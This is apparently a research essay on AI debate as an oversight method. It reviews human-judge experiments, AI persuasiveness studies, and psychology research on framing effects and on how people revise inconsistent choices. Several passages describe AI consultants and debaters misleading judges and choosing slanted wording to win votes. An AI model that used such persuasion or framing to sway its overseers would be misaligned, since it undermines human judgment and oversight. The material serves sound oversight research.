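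Their second study suggests that pointing judges to the right questions isn't enough. They asked 106 freelancers to research 48 questions each online, spending about 20 minutes on each question. Every question came with an answer from GPT-4, and 75 per cent of these answers were right. Half the freelancers also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Where GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts had judged that at least one of these points would probably lead towards the truth. The lists made no significant difference. Freelancers who had them answered 73 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 74 per cent for those who didn't. In the first wave of participants, those with lists did slightly but significantly worse. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

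### Debate compared with a single adviser

Debate did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The researchers surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, then went through three rounds with either two opposing AI debaters or one AI consultant, which the judge could question. The judge then answered again and justified the answer in writing. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers analysed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

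In the abstract of the published version, Rahman and colleagues report an advantage of 4 to 10 percentage points for debate over consultancy across claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They also report an advantage on COVID-19 of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. These last two figures are the gap between final accuracy after debate and after consultancy, though they are easy to misread as how much the judges improved. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, and about half of the 15.2 comes from the consultants making mainstream judges less accurate. The 4.7 is not statistically significant.

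| Judges and protocol | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

In 140 sessions, a judge who started with the right answer met a consultant who argued for the wrong one, and about half of these judges changed their minds. Consultants who argued for the right answer did better, persuading about three quarters of the judges who had started out wrong.

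Debate's advantage among mainstream judges came almost entirely from keeping those who were already right from switching to a wrong answer. These judges went from right to wrong in 8.6 per cent of debates and 22.9 per cent of consultancies, and from wrong to right in about 15 per cent of both. So an opponent seems to have been good at stopping another AI system from misleading the judge, but no better than a lone adviser at correcting the judge's existing mistakes, which is what considering the opposite is meant to do.

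This may also explain why Recchia and colleagues found so little. An opponent helps most when there is an error to expose, and their model was wrong a quarter of the time, whereas the consultants in Rahman and colleagues' study were wrong half of the time. The usefulness of debate would then depend on how often the supervised system is wrong, which a laboratory may not know.

### The 2026 experiment with human judges

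Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on ten topics in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and planets around other stars, selected because most people know little about them. Each person chose between a true and a false statement on a narrow point, went through one of five protocols, and chose again. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people whose general belief about the topic was right and people whose belief was wrong, so that they could see both the mistakes that debate corrected and the mistakes it caused.

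| Protocol | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question afterwards | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after adjusting for the number of tests). It is less impressive because these judges started below chance, while those in the other conditions started at about 50 per cent, and simply guessing again would be expected to bring them to about 50. Judging from the percentages, roughly 90 people read these debates and about 80 went through consultancy. With groups that small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

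The related question tested whether what judges learned carried over to something the debate hadn't covered. For example, a judge might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit of debate transfers to such questions, but their test of whether accuracy was better than chance gave an adjusted p-value of 1.0, the highest possible. They rely instead on the two debate groups finishing at almost the same accuracy. The margin of error on that comparison, about 15 points in one direction and 13 in the other, is too wide to show that the groups were equally accurate. The experiment was also too small to show that transfer fails, since the plausible range for accuracy on related questions runs from 49 to 67 per cent.

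Some judges then discussed the question with one to three others for 3 to 10 minutes. If Nemeth is right, meeting people who sincerely disagree should have helped them think. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent after reading the debate and 62.2 per cent after the discussion. This doesn't contradict Nemeth, because some groups may have agreed already and she measured thinking, not accuracy. But a laboratory can't assume that adding people who sincerely disagree to a debate will improve the verdicts. Combining the judges' separate votes after the debate worked at least as well as discussion, raising accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent.

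Carro and colleagues also found that language models acting as judges mostly gained nothing comparable from debate.

### Facts and biases

None of these experiments shows how much of the improvement came from new facts and how much from correcting a bias. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the debaters had reference sources to cite, and in Carro and colleagues' study, they knew far more than the judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information she lacks, and less when she has to give up a belief. If so, debate could help less on questions of value, where the judge often has most of the relevant facts and the main risk is that she weighs them badly.

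All of the experiments used questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues explain that subjects people have strong opinions about, such as politics, often have no agreed answer. A study could still measure whether a debate changed people's minds, but that wouldn't show that they judged better. Carro and colleagues plan to study such questions separately, using other measures such as bias and fairness.

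These studies also didn't isolate the effect of judges producing their own counterarguments. Rahman and colleagues had every judge write a justification and let every judge ask questions, under both protocols. Recchia and colleagues let everyone question the model. Some judges may have thought of good objections, but none of the studies compared judges who had to come up with objections with judges who didn't.

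### Relying on a persuasive opponent

Recent AI systems are persuasive enough that the judge's own thinking matters as a backup. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems persuaded people more reliably than expert humans, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the humans chose their issues, researched them, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses for success. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

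These were conversations with a single persuader, so they resemble consultancy. In a debate, a second AI system argues the other side, and the two systems' persuasive effects may cancel out. But this protects the judge only if the two are evenly matched on every question. If the true answer is hard to explain briefly, or the debater defending it chooses a poor argument, the judge has only the objections she can think of herself. These may be weaker than a good debater's, but she still has them when a debater argues badly.

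The researchers traced the AI's advantage to how quickly it could produce large amounts of information. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human reply speed and message length. Carro and colleagues' limit of 100 words a turn may therefore remove some of the advantage, but it wouldn't make the judge any better at noticing which claims are true.

Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, but say that this still needs testing. This would make the judge work on the opponent's arguments instead of only reading them, which may be a good compromise if people are better at criticising others' arguments than at thinking of their own. The risk is that the judge assesses the side she favours leniently and the other side harshly, as people did with the death penalty studies. Asking her whether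 she would accept the same evidence from the other debater would guard against that.

### Comparing the two sources directly

A laboratory could test whether self-made counterarguments add anything to a debate by giving the same debates to three groups of judges. Writers would each write the strongest reason against the answer they favour before voting. Readers would each receive a reason that one of the writers had written against that same answer. Rereaders would spend the same time rereading the transcript. If the writers did better than the readers, the benefit would come from thinking of the reason oneself. If the writers and readers did equally well and both beat the rereaders, the benefit would come from the content of the reason, which a person or a model could supply.

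Half of each group should read the debate in one order and half in the other, so that the laboratory can compare the size of the order effect even on questions of value. It could also count the different objections people considered, as *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026) proposes to do by scoring the variety of people's arguments against their own position. That paper notes that more diverse perspectives don't imply a better decision.

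On moral questions, readers might take a counterargument as a sign that they gave the wrong answer. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) has a sensible way to avoid this. Its participants judged moral dilemmas and then saw a counterargument to their answer. The experimenters had prepared one counterargument to each possible answer in advance. They told participants this, and also that the AI had not found their judgment incorrect. A debate laboratory could tell its readers the same thing, so that any change in their verdicts is more likely to come from the argument than from deference to whoever sent it.

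## Restating a question in another frame before answering

The corrections described so far leave the question's wording unchanged. To reduce the influence of that wording before people answer, researchers have tried asking them for reasons, having them restate the options, showing them both wordings, and letting opponents describe the same issue in competing terms.

The Many Labs project (2014) repeated the Asian disease problem with 36 samples totaling more than 6,000 people and found a clear framing effect, though only about half as large as in the original 1981 study. Detecting an effect half the size takes about four times as many people, so small experiments on how to weaken it can easily give misleading results.

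### Asking for reasons

Someone who has to explain a choice might notice other ways to look at it. Miller and Fagley (1991) gave people one version of the disease problem and some gambles over money, worded as gains or as losses, and asked half of them for a rationale. The wording had a significant effect only on people who gave no rationale.

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, reexamined this evidence and found it weak. Two of Miller and Fagley's problems showed a framing effect only when participants gave no rationale, but another showed one only when they did. Several others showed no effect in either group, although earlier researchers had documented effects of the same kind. Those problems couldn't show whether giving a rationale reduces framing effects.

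The psychologist Kazuhisa Takemura got mixed results when he asked people to justify their choices. In his 1994 experiment, those who did so showed no framing effect. In his 1993 experiment, 54 per cent of those who gave a justification chose the gamble when the wording described gains, and 81 per cent did when it described losses. He did not count this as a framing effect because most people preferred the gamble under either wording. LeBoeuf and Shafir disagree, and they seem right, since a 27-point difference matters even if the majority preference stays the same.

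Time to think may matter too. Takemura, in *Effect of Decision Time on Framing of Decision*, found the usual reversal among people who considered the problem only briefly, but not among those who had long enough to think. Sieck and Yates (1997) had people spend 50 minutes setting out their thinking before they could choose. That weakened the framing effect in the disease problem, but the share choosing the sure programme still differed by 18 points between the wordings, and Sieck and Yates did not report whether that gap was reliable. LeBoeuf and Shafir suspect that such a long delay may simply have distracted people from the original wording. If so, a debate judge with the transcript in front of her would benefit less from the extra time.

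In South Korea, 이 and 이 (2009), in *위험결정에서 인지처리수준이 틀 효과에 미치는 영향*, told some participants to choose on the basis of reasons. The framing effect on a life-and-death problem was significant in the control group but disappeared among these participants. Fagley and Miller (1987) and Levin and Chapman (1990) asked all participants for reasons and still found framing effects, but without a comparison group they couldn't tell whether the reasons had made the effects smaller.

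### Seven problems and 365 students

LeBoeuf and Shafir's own experiment was larger and covered more kinds of questions. They gave 365 Princeton undergraduates up to seven problems, each in one of two wordings, and asked half the students to briefly explain every choice. The table shows five of the problems.

| Choice | Answer counted | Under one wording | Under the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programmes against a disease | The gamble | 28% (lives saved) | 68% (deaths) |
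| A certain $400, or an even chance of $300 or $500 | The gamble | 28% (gains) | 57% (losses) |
| Surgery or radiation for cancer | Radiation | 27% (survival rates) | 51% (death rates) |
| Whether to buy a $20 theatre ticket | Buying | 83% (after losing $20) | 63% (after losing a ticket) |
| Two political candidates | Carl | 57% (Carl keeps the status quo) | 39% (his rival does) |

The other two problems asked what was fair, so they are the closest here to a debate about values. One presented the same fall in workers' real wages as either a pay cut or a raise smaller than inflation, and students rated the cut less fair (2.35 against 2.79 on a four-point scale).

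The other was a tax puzzle by the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose a household pays $5,000 in tax without a child and $4,000 with one. The government can call $5,000 the normal tax and give parents a $1,000 benefit, or call $4,000 the normal tax and charge the childless a $1,000 surcharge. Either way, the sum is the difference between the two bills. LeBoeuf and Shafir asked whether this sum should be larger for the poor than for the rich (scored 1), the same (0) or smaller (−1). The average was 0.45 when they called it a benefit and −0.90 when they called it a surcharge. People want to be generous to poor parents and lenient towards poor people without children, but the same sum can't be both larger and smaller for the poor.

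Explaining their choices did not protect the students from framing effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir tested 28 interactions between wording, explanations and how much a student enjoys thinking, and only one was significant. It was in the opposite direction, with the wording of the cancer problem clearly affecting students who explained their choice but not those who didn't. By a rough calculation, the 234 students who did the disease problem were enough to detect a complete removal of the effect, but an experiment of that size would miss a halving more than half the time. The lack of any consistent reduction across seven problems partly makes up for this limited sensitivity.

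An 18-statement questionnaire measured the students' need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy thinking. Their scores had almost no correlation (0.02) with how often they followed the wording. Smith and Levin (1996) had found a framing effect only among people who scored low on this trait, but their study had fewer participants, and the high scorers leaned in the same direction as the low scorers. *Decision framing* (Simon, Fagley and Halleran, 2004) also describes need for cognition and the way people process the options as moderating the effect, so the question remains open. Still, choosing judges who enjoy thinking doesn't look like a dependable remedy.

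### Why more thought stays inside the frame

People understand "the dog bit the man" and "the man was bitten by the dog" as the same event without trying. LeBoeuf and Shafir argue that people don't do the same with options. People react to "200 saved" or "400 dead" without first converting the two descriptions into a common form, so any further thinking starts from the wording they were given.

Someone who reads about lives saved might write that it would be reckless to risk 200 certain lives on a one-in-three chance, whereas someone who reads about deaths might write that she can't accept 400 deaths when there is any chance of saving everyone. Both arguments are reasonable and sincere, and a reviewer would find neither careless. Each wording brings different reasons to mind, which resembles the selective accessibility that Mussweiler and colleagues use to explain anchoring.

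LeBoeuf and Shafir also cite studies in which experts were as susceptible to framing as novices, and people with money at stake were as susceptible as people without. Deciding in groups may not help either, because Milch (2008) found that groups whose members already knew each other showed a framing effect similar to that of individuals on a risky choice. A panel of debate judges who all read the same wording would probably be biased in the same direction.

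Some kinds of thinking have reduced framing effects more. Hodgkinson and colleagues (1999) gave management students, and then senior managers at a bank, a business strategy problem worded as gains or as losses. The framing effect nearly disappeared among people who drew a map of the factors involved and how they affected one another before choosing, but remained among those who drew the map afterward. Wright and Goodwin (2002) replied that simply telling people with managerial experience to think harder could do the same, which is hard to reconcile with the Princeton results.

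In another experiment that LeBoeuf and Shafir mention, Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996) lengthened the scenario to explain why saving some of the people meant losing the others. Framing effects then disappeared, and people consistently chose the gamble when lives were at stake and the sure option when property was.

A map and a longer story add information that the original wording left out, whereas asking for a reason lets people defend the choice the wording already suggested. This difference would explain much of the conflict between these studies, though none was designed to test it.

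### Restating the options or seeing both wordings

An instruction to restate the question would make the judge work out the missing frame herself. Suppose the city choosing between the low and high flood walls has 1,000 homes in the flood zone. The judge would write that the low wall, which protects 600 homes, leaves 400 exposed, and that the high wall, which protects 900, leaves 100 exposed. The high wall protects 50% more homes than the low wall, but it also leaves only a quarter as many exposed, which sounds far more impressive.

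People can restate a question in another frame when prompted. LeBoeuf and Shafir note that people who see both versions of the disease problem understand that the two are equivalent. But they still feel drawn to the sure programme when they read one version and to the gamble when they read the other, much as a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations even for a viewer who knows about both.

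James Druckman (2001) gave some people a disease problem that stated both the lives saved and the deaths for each programme, and their choices fell between those of people who saw only one description. This is probably an improvement, since neither description is presented alone. But an average in the middle could come from people who weighed both descriptions or from people who relied on whichever one affected them more. The wording that a judge reads or writes last may also have more influence, so half the judges should start with one wording and half with the other.

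People have to see both wordings before they first answer. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's second experiment, 292 students answered the disease problem in one wording and then, about 50 minutes later, in the other. Among students who scored high on need for cognition, 79 per cent chose the same programme both times, compared with 65 per cent of low scorers.

The wording still affected careful thinkers' first answers. A quarter of the students who first read about lives saved chose the gamble, compared with 57 per cent of those who first read about deaths, and high and low scorers did not differ. The careful students were consistent with an answer that the first wording had already shaped. If a laboratory asks judges to vote and then shows them the other wording, and few change their minds, it may therefore be measuring their wish to be consistent.

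### When the two wordings don't mean the same thing

Treating a changed answer as a mistake is only fair if the two descriptions are equivalent, and those in the disease problem may not be. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and in ordinary speech a number often means "at least". (Someone who has five children can truthfully say that she has three.) Read that way, the sure programme saves 200 people or more, while the gamble saves 200 on average, so the sure programme is better. In the other version, 400 or more people die under the sure programme and 400 on average die under the gamble, so the gamble is better. Someone who reads the numbers this way can consistently pick the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

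Mandel (2014) found that most people read the numbers as minimums, and that the framing effect vanished when he specified that exactly 200 people would be saved. But when later experimenters removed the ambiguity in other ways, students and middle-aged adults who assumed the other 400 would die still showed a robust framing effect. The two results don't fit together well. The ambiguity may enlarge the effect in some versions of the problem, but the effect doesn't seem to depend on it.

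Wording can also carry information. A speaker is more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full a moment ago, so a listener who hears "half empty" and guesses that the glass was recently full is often right. Two experiments in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) suggest that such inferences help to cause framing effects when a description has a positive and a negative form. A judge can sensibly draw these inferences when the speaker is a neutral engineer, but they are much less safe when the speaker is a debater who has learned which words win.

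Frisch separates true framing effects, in which an irrelevant feature of a problem changes the choice, from pseudo framing effects, which bear more on theories of how people ought to choose. The lost theatre ticket may be a pseudo framing effect. Someone who loses the ticket is $20 poorer, just like someone who loses a $20 note, but she may feel that she has already paid for this play once. An economist would call that difference immaterial, though a theatregoer might disagree. LeBoeuf and Shafir concede that the two versions of this problem, and of the one about the candidates, differ in more than their description.

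Such disagreements are normal on questions of value. One easy check before using a pair of wordings is to ask separate readers to fill in what is left unstated. If people who read "the low wall protects 600 homes" don't say that 400 stay at risk, the wordings aren't equivalent for them. Another check is to show readers both descriptions and ask whether anything in one would justify a different answer. If many of them name something, the pair can't be used to test for framing.

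### Opposing frames in politics

Political scientists use "framing" more loosely and mostly study frames that stress different considerations, such as free speech or public safety when an extremist group wants to hold a rally. These frames are not equivalent, so a change of opinion between them isn't a framing effect in the strict sense. The research is still useful for debate because it shows what happens when each side chooses its own description.

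Chong and Druckman (2007) ran experiments with adults and college students on such a rally and on limits to urban growth. They had other people rate how persuasive various frames were, then showed participants one or more frames, on one side or both, with some repeated. A frame's persuasiveness mattered more than how often participants saw it. Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled each other out, but when a weak frame faced a strong one, participants followed the strong one, and the weak frame sometimes hurt its own side.

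Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, but Limited* combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, negligible effects on behaviour, and only small effects when frames competed. A debate judge's verdict is a reported opinion, so the results on attitudes are probably the relevant ones. Showing the judge competing frames also seems worthwhile, since framing effects were small in those studies.

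Real campaigns often lack this balance. Chong and Wolinsky-Nahmias describe ballot measures on growth and conservation in Oregon, New Mexico and Arizona, and argue that two-sided discussion can offset framing but that frames still move opinion when one side has more money or a better organisation. Two copies of one AI model have equal resources, so a debate between them should be more balanced, though their frames may not be equally good. In Chong and Druckman's experiments a strong frame was one that people found persuasive, but a persuasive frame doesn't necessarily lead to a better answer.

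When people already know an issue well, frames may reinforce their existing loyalties. In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) surveyed Swiss voters during a heated referendum on immigration. Voters moved further towards the party they already supported, whichever way the frames and party cues pointed. A judge with firm views on immigration might likewise respond to both debaters' frames by moving further towards the side they already favour.

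### Neutral wording and who writes it

A debater has a good reason to challenge a description slanted against its side, because the slant loses it votes. If the question speaks of homes protected and this favours the low wall, the debater arguing for the high wall should mention the 400 homes left exposed, because the other debater won't. So a debate usually includes someone with a motive to restate the question, unlike advice from a single adviser. But that debater has to notice the slant and use some of its limited words to correct it, and the judge may dismiss the restatement as spin. The debater will also choose the description that helps it most, which may be as slanted as the original.

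When the debate rules supply the restatement, neither side has to use words on it or notice the framing. For quantities, the restatement can always give the total and both parts, as in "Of 1,000 homes, the low wall protects 600 and leaves 400 exposed." The organisers can randomise the order of the two parts. Giving both parts also makes clear that "600" means exactly 600, not "at least 600".

Most value questions have no set procedure for finding a neutral wording. For example, one side calls a group of residents "illegal" and the other calls them "undocumented", and a writer who looks for a third word will find that it suits one side better than the other. If LeBoeuf and Shafir are right that options have no standard form apart from their descriptions, there may be no neutral wording, only wordings that both sides can accept.

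The organisers would naturally write the restatement, but a judge who reads that the low wall "leaves 400 homes exposed" may conclude that they think the wall is inadequate, whether or not she wants to please them. Printing both descriptions of the wall removes that hint.

When the organisers assign the sides, the debaters could write the question themselves before a coin toss decides who argues what. Neither would gain by slanting the wording, because neither would know which side it would argue. This doesn't work when the debaters pick their own answers, as Irving and colleagues originally proposed. In that case, each debater could propose a wording and object to phrases in the other's, and the judge would see both versions of every disputed phrase. She would then know which parts of the description are disputed, though the debaters can still agree on a phrase that misleads her.

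## How people resolve their own inconsistent choices

Someone who gives opposite answers to the same question under two wordings can still settle the matter if somebody shows her both answers. Psychologists and economists have tested this mostly with gambles over money. The procedure has four steps:

1. A person makes a series of choices without knowing which ones the researchers will compare.
2. The researchers look for choices that conflict.
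3. They show her each conflict, with both choices side by side.
4. She may change either choice, change both or leave both alone. If the choices break a rule that she accepted earlier, she may also give up the rule.

In some experiments, like the disease problem, people choose between the same options twice, described differently each time. In others, the options differ, and the choices conflict only because they break a general rule, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A person can reasonably reject such a rule, but it is much harder to defend wanting a policy under one description and rejecting it under another that means the same.

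### Arguments for and against a rule

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais put two choices to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose answers broke a rule of his own theory. Savage later set out the problem as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, safe | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First question, risky | Nothing | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
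| Second question, safe | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Second question, risky | Nothing | $2.5 million | Nothing |

Within each question, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes. Under Savage's rule, a version of the independence axiom, people should ignore those tickets, which makes the two questions identical. Many people still take the safe option in the first question and the risky one in the second, as Savage did at first. On reflection he switched to the safe option in the second question and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

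In *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, MacCrimmon (1968) had business executives make choices, read arguments for and against five rules of this kind, and discuss them freely for about half an hour. He then let them revise their choices. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) report in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* that most choices fitted the rules either at the start or after the discussion. This suggests that executives who broke a rule often revised the choice to fit it, although the total includes choices that never broke one. Later researchers worried that the experimenter had unintentionally steered the executives. After half an hour with an expert on decision theory, an executive can probably tell which answer the expert prefers.

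In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of a conversation. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Allais's, showed each person an argument for the position they had not taken, and let them choose again. Few people changed their choices, and breaking Savage's rule remained the most common pattern. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. They found the argument against the rule more convincing, but most followed it in the Allais problem.

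A recent repeat with 147 people in Germany, who chose for real money, also left the number of violations almost unchanged. At first, 60 people broke the rule, and 32 of them followed it after reading the argument in its favour. But 33 of the 87 who had followed the rule broke it after reading Allais's argument, bringing the total to 61. The arguments moved about as many people away from the rule as towards it, so it is hard to treat the executives' revisions as proof that they endorsed the rules.

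### Showing the conflict without an argument

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and showed the same investments in seven ways. For example, one screen might show a coin toss that led to a second coin toss, while another showed the resulting 25 per cent chances directly. The researchers gave the students no arguments and never stated a rule.

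When a student's choices on two such screens differed, the computer showed her both and asked whether the situations differed enough to justify different choices. If she thought they didn't, she picked the choice she preferred for both. She could also change her mind and keep both choices as they were, or swap them. About half the time, the researchers asked the same question about two choices that already agreed.

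Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, conflicting choices became consistent 46 per cent of the time, while choices that already agreed changed only 1.9 per cent of the time. Both sessions included repeated rounds of revision, and over the two sessions conflicts fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of those possible. Some conflicts returned between the sessions, but the students began the second with fewer than they began the first.

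One kind of conflict did not become rarer. After turning down a safe investment, students sometimes took a different amount of risk than when they faced the same choice without having turned anything down. This happened in 13.9 per cent of possible cases at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. Under standard theory the rejected investment is irrelevant, but many students apparently did not treat it that way. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that it may serve as a point of comparison, although their simple model of this did not fit the data.

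### Letting people give up the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first tested which rules of choice people accept, then looked for violations. They showed 110 students six rules, using coloured circles to stand for lotteries. Each student could let a rule determine her choice, with real money at stake, or choose for herself. About 85 per cent accepted each rule. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A", which about 10 per cent accepted.

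The students then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to produce violations. Those who had accepted a rule broke it as often as those who had not. Afterwards, the researchers showed students each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices, and the students could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended in each way, leaving out one rule with only 22 conflicts. A few students did something else, such as changing a choice in a way that still broke the rule.

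| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Gave up the rule | Kept the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same question comes up again | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Ignore what two lotteries have in common (independence) | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
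| Pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any given prize | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| All six rules | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 |
| Opposites of the rules | 124 | 20 | 35 | 33 |

Students changed their choices more often than they gave up a rule, but they left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved. Some questions about the second rule in the table included a decoy of the kind that produces the attraction effect. Students who broke that rule usually changed their choice once they saw the conflict, so they may not have wanted a decoy to influence them.

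Students changed their choices to fit independence, the rule on which Savage and Allais disagreed, much less often than to fit the first three rules in the table. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version online with 500 people, focused on independence and its opposite. People who had accepted a rule and broken it changed their choices to fit it 31 per cent of the time, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. Inattention may explain much of this, since online participants understood the rules less well. But if people will follow a rule that makes no sense as readily as a sensible one, their revisions are poor evidence that their original choices were mistakes.

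People who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were also about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the rule as to give up the rule (36 against 17 per cent). People who scored above average did each about equally often. If changing choices to fit the rule took careful thought, we would expect above-average scorers to favour it more than below-average scorers did.

### Revising without any mention of a conflict

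In *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions*, Breig and Feldman (2024) study what people do when they can change earlier answers. Their *Pre-Analysis Plan for Risky Mistakes and Revisions* (2019) starts from the fact that people don't always choose the same way when they face the same choice several times. They gave people the same 25 risky choices twice in a row, then let them revise some of their answers, without pointing out a conflict or stating a rule.

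Benjamin and colleagues report results from an earlier draft. On an index where 1 means that choices fit expected utility theory perfectly, the average rose from 0.676 to 0.761 after people revised their choices. This is about a quarter of the way to 1, so most of the inconsistency remained. The index probably understates the change, because people could revise only some of their answers. Those who stayed inconsistent may not have noticed the inconsistency, so their final answers don't show that they rejected the theory.

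A little extra time can reduce the attraction effect, a bias that accountability may strengthen. Gaudeul and Crosetto (2019) let people update a choice over 20 seconds and found the effect in their initial choices but not in their final ones.

### Three readings of a revision

When a person revises a choice, she may be correcting a mistake. She may instead be giving the researcher the answer she thinks he wants. Or she may have had no settled preference until the procedure led her to form one. Each explanation predicts something different:

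| Test | Corrected a mistake | Complied with the researcher | Formed a new preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer revisions where nothing conflicts | Few changes | Many changes, unless she thinks he wants consistency | Few changes |
| Let her accept a rule that makes no sense | She gives up the rule | She changes her choices to fit it | Either |
| Ask the original questions again weeks later | Revised answer returns | Old answer returns | Either |
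| Vary which choice she sees first | Same final answer | Same final answer, unless the order hints at his view | Final answer may depend on the order |

The Cornell students rarely changed choices that already agreed, so they did not take the prompt simply as a request to change something. But students who guessed that the researchers wanted consistency would also have changed only the conflicting choices. Better evidence against compliance is that one kind of conflict did not decline, because students trying to look consistent would presumably have removed it too.

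A neutral prompt reduces the pressure to comply but doesn't measure how much remains. Benjamin and colleagues criticize their own prompt, which told students they had chosen one option in one question "but" another in the other. They recommend "and", because "but" hints at an error. Nielsen and Rehbeck told students only that the rule implied a different choice, and let them change either the choice or the rule. Even so, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes their method as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching".

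Letting people keep both choices gives them a way to disagree, and many used it, though not necessarily to defend a considered view. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where students had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33 per cent of conflicts unchanged at the first opportunity to revise and 65 per cent at the last, probably because they had become tired.

Asking people for their reasons helps separate these cases. When the Cornell students kept different choices, they said 57 per cent of the time that the situations were different enough, and 25 per cent of the time that some options were equally good. Mongin (2017) recommends reviving a 1970s method in which researchers asked people for the reasons behind their choices and used those reasons to draw conclusions about what is rational.

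When the students revised their choices, they said 46 per cent of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38 per cent of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count the second explanation as support for the rule, because they think the students came to understand their preferences better, but it sounds at least as much like the students formed new ones.

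The second session gives some evidence against pure compliance. Students' choices matched across the two sessions 68.1 per cent of the time before revision and 72.2 per cent after it, so students were revising towards the same answers both times. But the gain is small, and a preference formed during the first session could last for weeks. To tell a new preference from a corrected mistake, researchers would have to present the conflict differently to different people and see whether they settle on different answers.

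Some philosophers would call this process a search for reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for the state a person reaches by adjusting her general principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Neither automatically has priority. Nielsen and Rehbeck's students could make such adjustments because they could change either the choice or the rule, whereas the Cornell students never saw a rule. But one rule and a few lotteries on a screen are a very small part of what Rawls had in mind. People also don't have to resolve every conflict at once. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that people naturally side with a rule in some cases and with their own choice in others, without abandoning either in general.

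### A judge who contradicts herself

Suppose Alice and Bob debate the disease problem. Alice defends the certain plan, which saves exactly 200 of the 600 people, and Bob defends the gamble. A judge reads the debate with the outcomes described as lives saved and rules for Alice. Weeks later, she reads the same debate with the outcomes described as deaths, so that exactly 400 people will die under Alice's plan, and rules for Bob. The experimenters show her both rulings and ask whether they should be the same or it makes sense for them to differ.

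If the judge changes her second ruling, Alice wins under both descriptions. She has accepted that the wording should not decide the matter, and she prefers the certain plan now that she can see both descriptions. This doesn't show that she preferred it all along and that the description in terms of deaths misled her. Changing the first ruling instead wouldn't show that Bob's gamble was her real preference either. Benjamin and colleagues expected people to revise towards their answers on the simpler screens, but found no sign of this. A laboratory therefore shouldn't assume that one wording brings out a judge's real opinion.

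Researchers need to compare many judges' revisions to tell whether the procedure produced the judges' answers. Suppose 80 judges contradict themselves in this way and then settle on one plan. Half of them saw the ruling on lives saved at the top of the screen, and the other half saw the ruling on deaths there. If 28 of the 40 judges in one group and 27 of the 40 in the other settle on Alice's plan, the layout probably didn't matter much. If the numbers are 28 and 12, the layout decided many of the verdicts, and the procedure has replaced one framing effect with another.

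If the judge keeps both rulings, the laboratory should ask her why:

- She may say that the plans are equally good. The wording then only broke a tie, and the laboratory should record a tie. Otherwise, training would reward whichever debater found the better wording.
- She may say that "400 people will die" makes it sound as if the plan kills them. The two descriptions then don't mean the same to her, and the fault may lie in the test.
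- She may have no reason, especially if this is her thirtieth pair of rulings that day. The laboratory could ask her again when she is fresh.

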